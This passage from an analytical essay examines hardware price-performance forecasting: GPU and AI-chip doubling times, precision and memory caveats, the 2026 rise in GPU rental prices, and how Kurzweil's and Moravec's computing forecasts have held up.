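The forecast also depended on counting rockets and aircraft as one technology. Carl Anderson of IBM said in 2009 that aircraft performance had grown exponentially only until aircraft reached the speed of sound, which they had already done when the Air Force drew its curve. For aircraft alone, the trend ended almost immediately. Including rockets extends it for a few more years through a change of technology, much as Kurzweil describes for computing, but it then stopped because no successor made people's journeys exponentially faster.

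The Air Force's curve therefore predicted the next milestone correctly but was useless as a guide to the following decades. It is also famous because it worked, and people rarely retell failed forecasts. Still, it shows that a curve through unrelated projects can predict a surprising result, and that a correct short-term forecast doesn't guarantee a correct longer-term one.

### Graphics chips from 2006 to 2021

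AI Impacts (2017) checked whether computing price-performance was still following its long-run trend. GPUs had become the cheapest source of computation, and at the rate their price-performance grew between 2011 and 2017, a tenfold gain would take 10 to 16 years. Over the previous quarter century, a tenfold gain had taken four years.

A forecaster who in 2011 extended the rate of tenfold every four years would have expected a 32-fold improvement by 2017. GPUs improved between 2.4-fold and fourfold, so the forecast would have been about ten times too high. A forecast based on the 75-year average, tenfold every eight years, would have been much closer, at 5.6-fold. The older data used somewhat different measures of performance, which could explain part of the gap.

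Researchers at AI Impacts repeatedly got unbelievable results and then searched for the mistake responsible. They warned that any errors remaining in their data would tend to favour results they already found believable. But a second source, the test results and prices collected by the company PassMark, gave a similar doubling time of 3.7 years.

The research group Epoch AI later assembled a larger data set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent range of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the best GPU of each month, the doubling took longer, at 2.95 years. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, it took 2.07 years, though this difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate arose because laboratories moved to better chips as their budgets grew.

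A single line through the whole period also hides the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found after 2015. The 2.46 years is therefore not a good estimate of the current rate, but it is a useful check on claims of faster growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that GPUs become 25 times faster every five years. At that rate they would become more than 15,000 times faster over 15 years, while the GPUs in Epoch AI's data became about 90 times faster.

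### AI chips since 2023

The newest purchase data show faster progress. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives the 49 percent figure.

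| Period | Hardware and measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2017 | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit operations | 3.0 to 4.8 years |
| 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs, 32-bit operations | 2.5 years |
| 2006–2021 | Best GPU of each month, 32-bit operations | 3.0 years |
| 2023–2025 | Average spending on AI chips, adjusted for precision | 1.7 years |

Three years is a short record, and the result depends on how one calculates the rate. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. This calculation uses only the end points, which are all that matter if performance per dollar follows a random walk.

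Progress was also very uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for almost four fifths of spending. The older H100's price-performance had improved by only about 25 percent in three years, because of price cuts and inflation.

Today's curve therefore depends heavily on Nvidia's next design and its price. A late or overpriced generation from Nvidia would affect most of the market, whereas one company's late product had little effect on the average when dozens of companies sold competing computers. Buyers do have alternatives, such as Google's TPU v6e chip. Its performance per dollar is 5.9 times the H100's when calculated from what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

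In a 2020 report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that price-performance would be doubling every 2.5 years around 2025. Growth has so far been somewhat faster, though the two measures are not identical.

### Lower precision and memory

Chips can process less precise numbers faster, so a chart that counts operations without regard to precision would show a switch to such numbers as pure progress. Epoch AI's recent measure avoids this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each one, so 100 operations on 16-bit numbers score the same as 200 on 8-bit numbers.

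Charts that stick to one precision can understate performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations and notes that modern AI training, which typically uses lower precision, may run faster than its chart implies.

Switching to lower-precision numbers can make price-performance appear to grow much faster. If 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, it would grow 17-fold in a decade. If users also moved from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers over the same period, and each halving of the bits doubled the speed, operations per dollar would grow about 130-fold, and the doubling time would appear to be 1.4 years. This gain is limited, because only two more halvings are possible before numbers reach a single bit.

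Earlier estimates disagree about how much lower precision has sped up the trend. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal that found doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, 3.0 years for 16-bit operations and 1.8 years for a specialised 16-bit calculation. Epoch AI thought the fastest estimate was based on too few chips. Its own 16-bit data gave a doubling time of 2.3 years, almost the same as its own 32-bit figure.

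Memory has improved more slowly than processing speed. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises a study of AI hardware, memory capacity and the speed of moving data each take about four years to double, while computing performance takes 2.3 years. At those rates, a chip's calculations per second would grow 11-fold over eight years, but its memory would grow only fourfold. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data would gain much less than the price-performance curve suggests.

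Memory prices have recently risen, contrary to the trend. From October 2026, the cloud company Nebius raised its price for one type of rented memory by about 41 percent and its prices for Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent, according to 钛媒体's Chinese-language news item *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

### When old chips cost more to rent

Computing became more expensive in 2026 for the many AI developers who rent chips by the hour. The Chinese-language newspaper article *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026) reported in November that the rent for an H100 had risen by almost 60 percent in a year. A developer who spent the same amount renting H100s therefore got about 37 percent less computing than a year earlier.

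The H100's rent ended up about 2.4 times as high as the trend in purchase prices implied. Had rents followed that trend, the H100's would have fallen by about a third as better chips arrived. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described surge pricing in the rental market. When buyers can't get enough new chips, they bid up the price of old ones, even if the engineering has improved a lot.

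Advertised prices follow a similar but less uniform pattern. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked the listings of 75 providers from October 2024 to November 2026. The median price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. The middle group, which includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The models on offer changed over this period, so part of the increase for the newest group may come from more powerful chips being added.

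Customers also don't necessarily pay the advertised price. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, almost 30 percent above an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The increase in rental prices may already be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia hardware. Rental prices had fallen before. AI Impacts found that the hourly price of one cloud computer dropped from $1.17 in 2015 to $0.62 in 2017.

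The price of renting a chip depends on electricity costs, interest rates and scarcity as well as the chip's quality. Rental prices are therefore a poor measure of engineering progress, but forecasters need to consider them when predicting when a project will become affordable. In 2026, a price-performance curve based on purchase prices could have been accurate and still misled anyone planning to rent.

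### Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates

Kurzweil predicted in a 2001 essay that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. According to Epoch AI's data, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second on average. How many calculations per second that represents depends on their precision.

| What counts as a calculation | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from Kurzweil's forecast |
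|---|---|---|
| A 16-bit operation | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 230-fold |
| An 8-bit operation | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 110-fold |
| An 8-bit operation on Google's TPU v6e | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 44-fold |
| A single bit-operation | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14-fold |

The forecast was too optimistic on every measure. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gaps by less than a factor of two. But these figures use the chips' theoretical peak speeds and leave out the cost of the servers that house them, so they understate the shortfall. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second in about 2037, about 14 years later than forecast.

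Moravec's forecast has done much better. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, before 2030, also for $1,000. In 2025, AMD's RX 9060 XT offered about 8.6 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second per $1,000. A dollar bought roughly twice as much in 1998 as in 2025, so in 1998 dollars the card had already passed his target. This comparison favors Moravec, because a graphics card needs a computer around it and can't run every program at its peak speed. But even if correcting for this cut the figure to a third, AI chips' recent rate of improvement would make up the difference in less than three years.

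Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 200, which makes their forecasts look further apart than their views on hardware were. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy Moravec's 10¹⁴ calculations per second in late 2016. Counting 16-bit operations, the average AI chip still delivered slightly less than that per $1,000 at the end of 2025. Progress that the formula predicted would take about 15 years from 2001 therefore took about 25.

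A constant doubling time would have predicted growth since 2001 more accurately than Kurzweil's formula. The formula gives 4.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2001. Measured in 16-bit operations, that figure had grown about 20,000-fold by the end of 2025, whereas the formula implies growth of more than 10 million-fold. The price-performance of Nordhaus's typical machines doubled about every 1.7 years between 1940 and 2000, and extending that average from Kurzweil's 2001 figure gives roughly 25,000-fold growth. The close match is partly luck, since counting 8-bit operations would double the actual gain. The pace also varied widely, and in several years GPUs improved less than half as fast as a 1.7-year doubling time implies.
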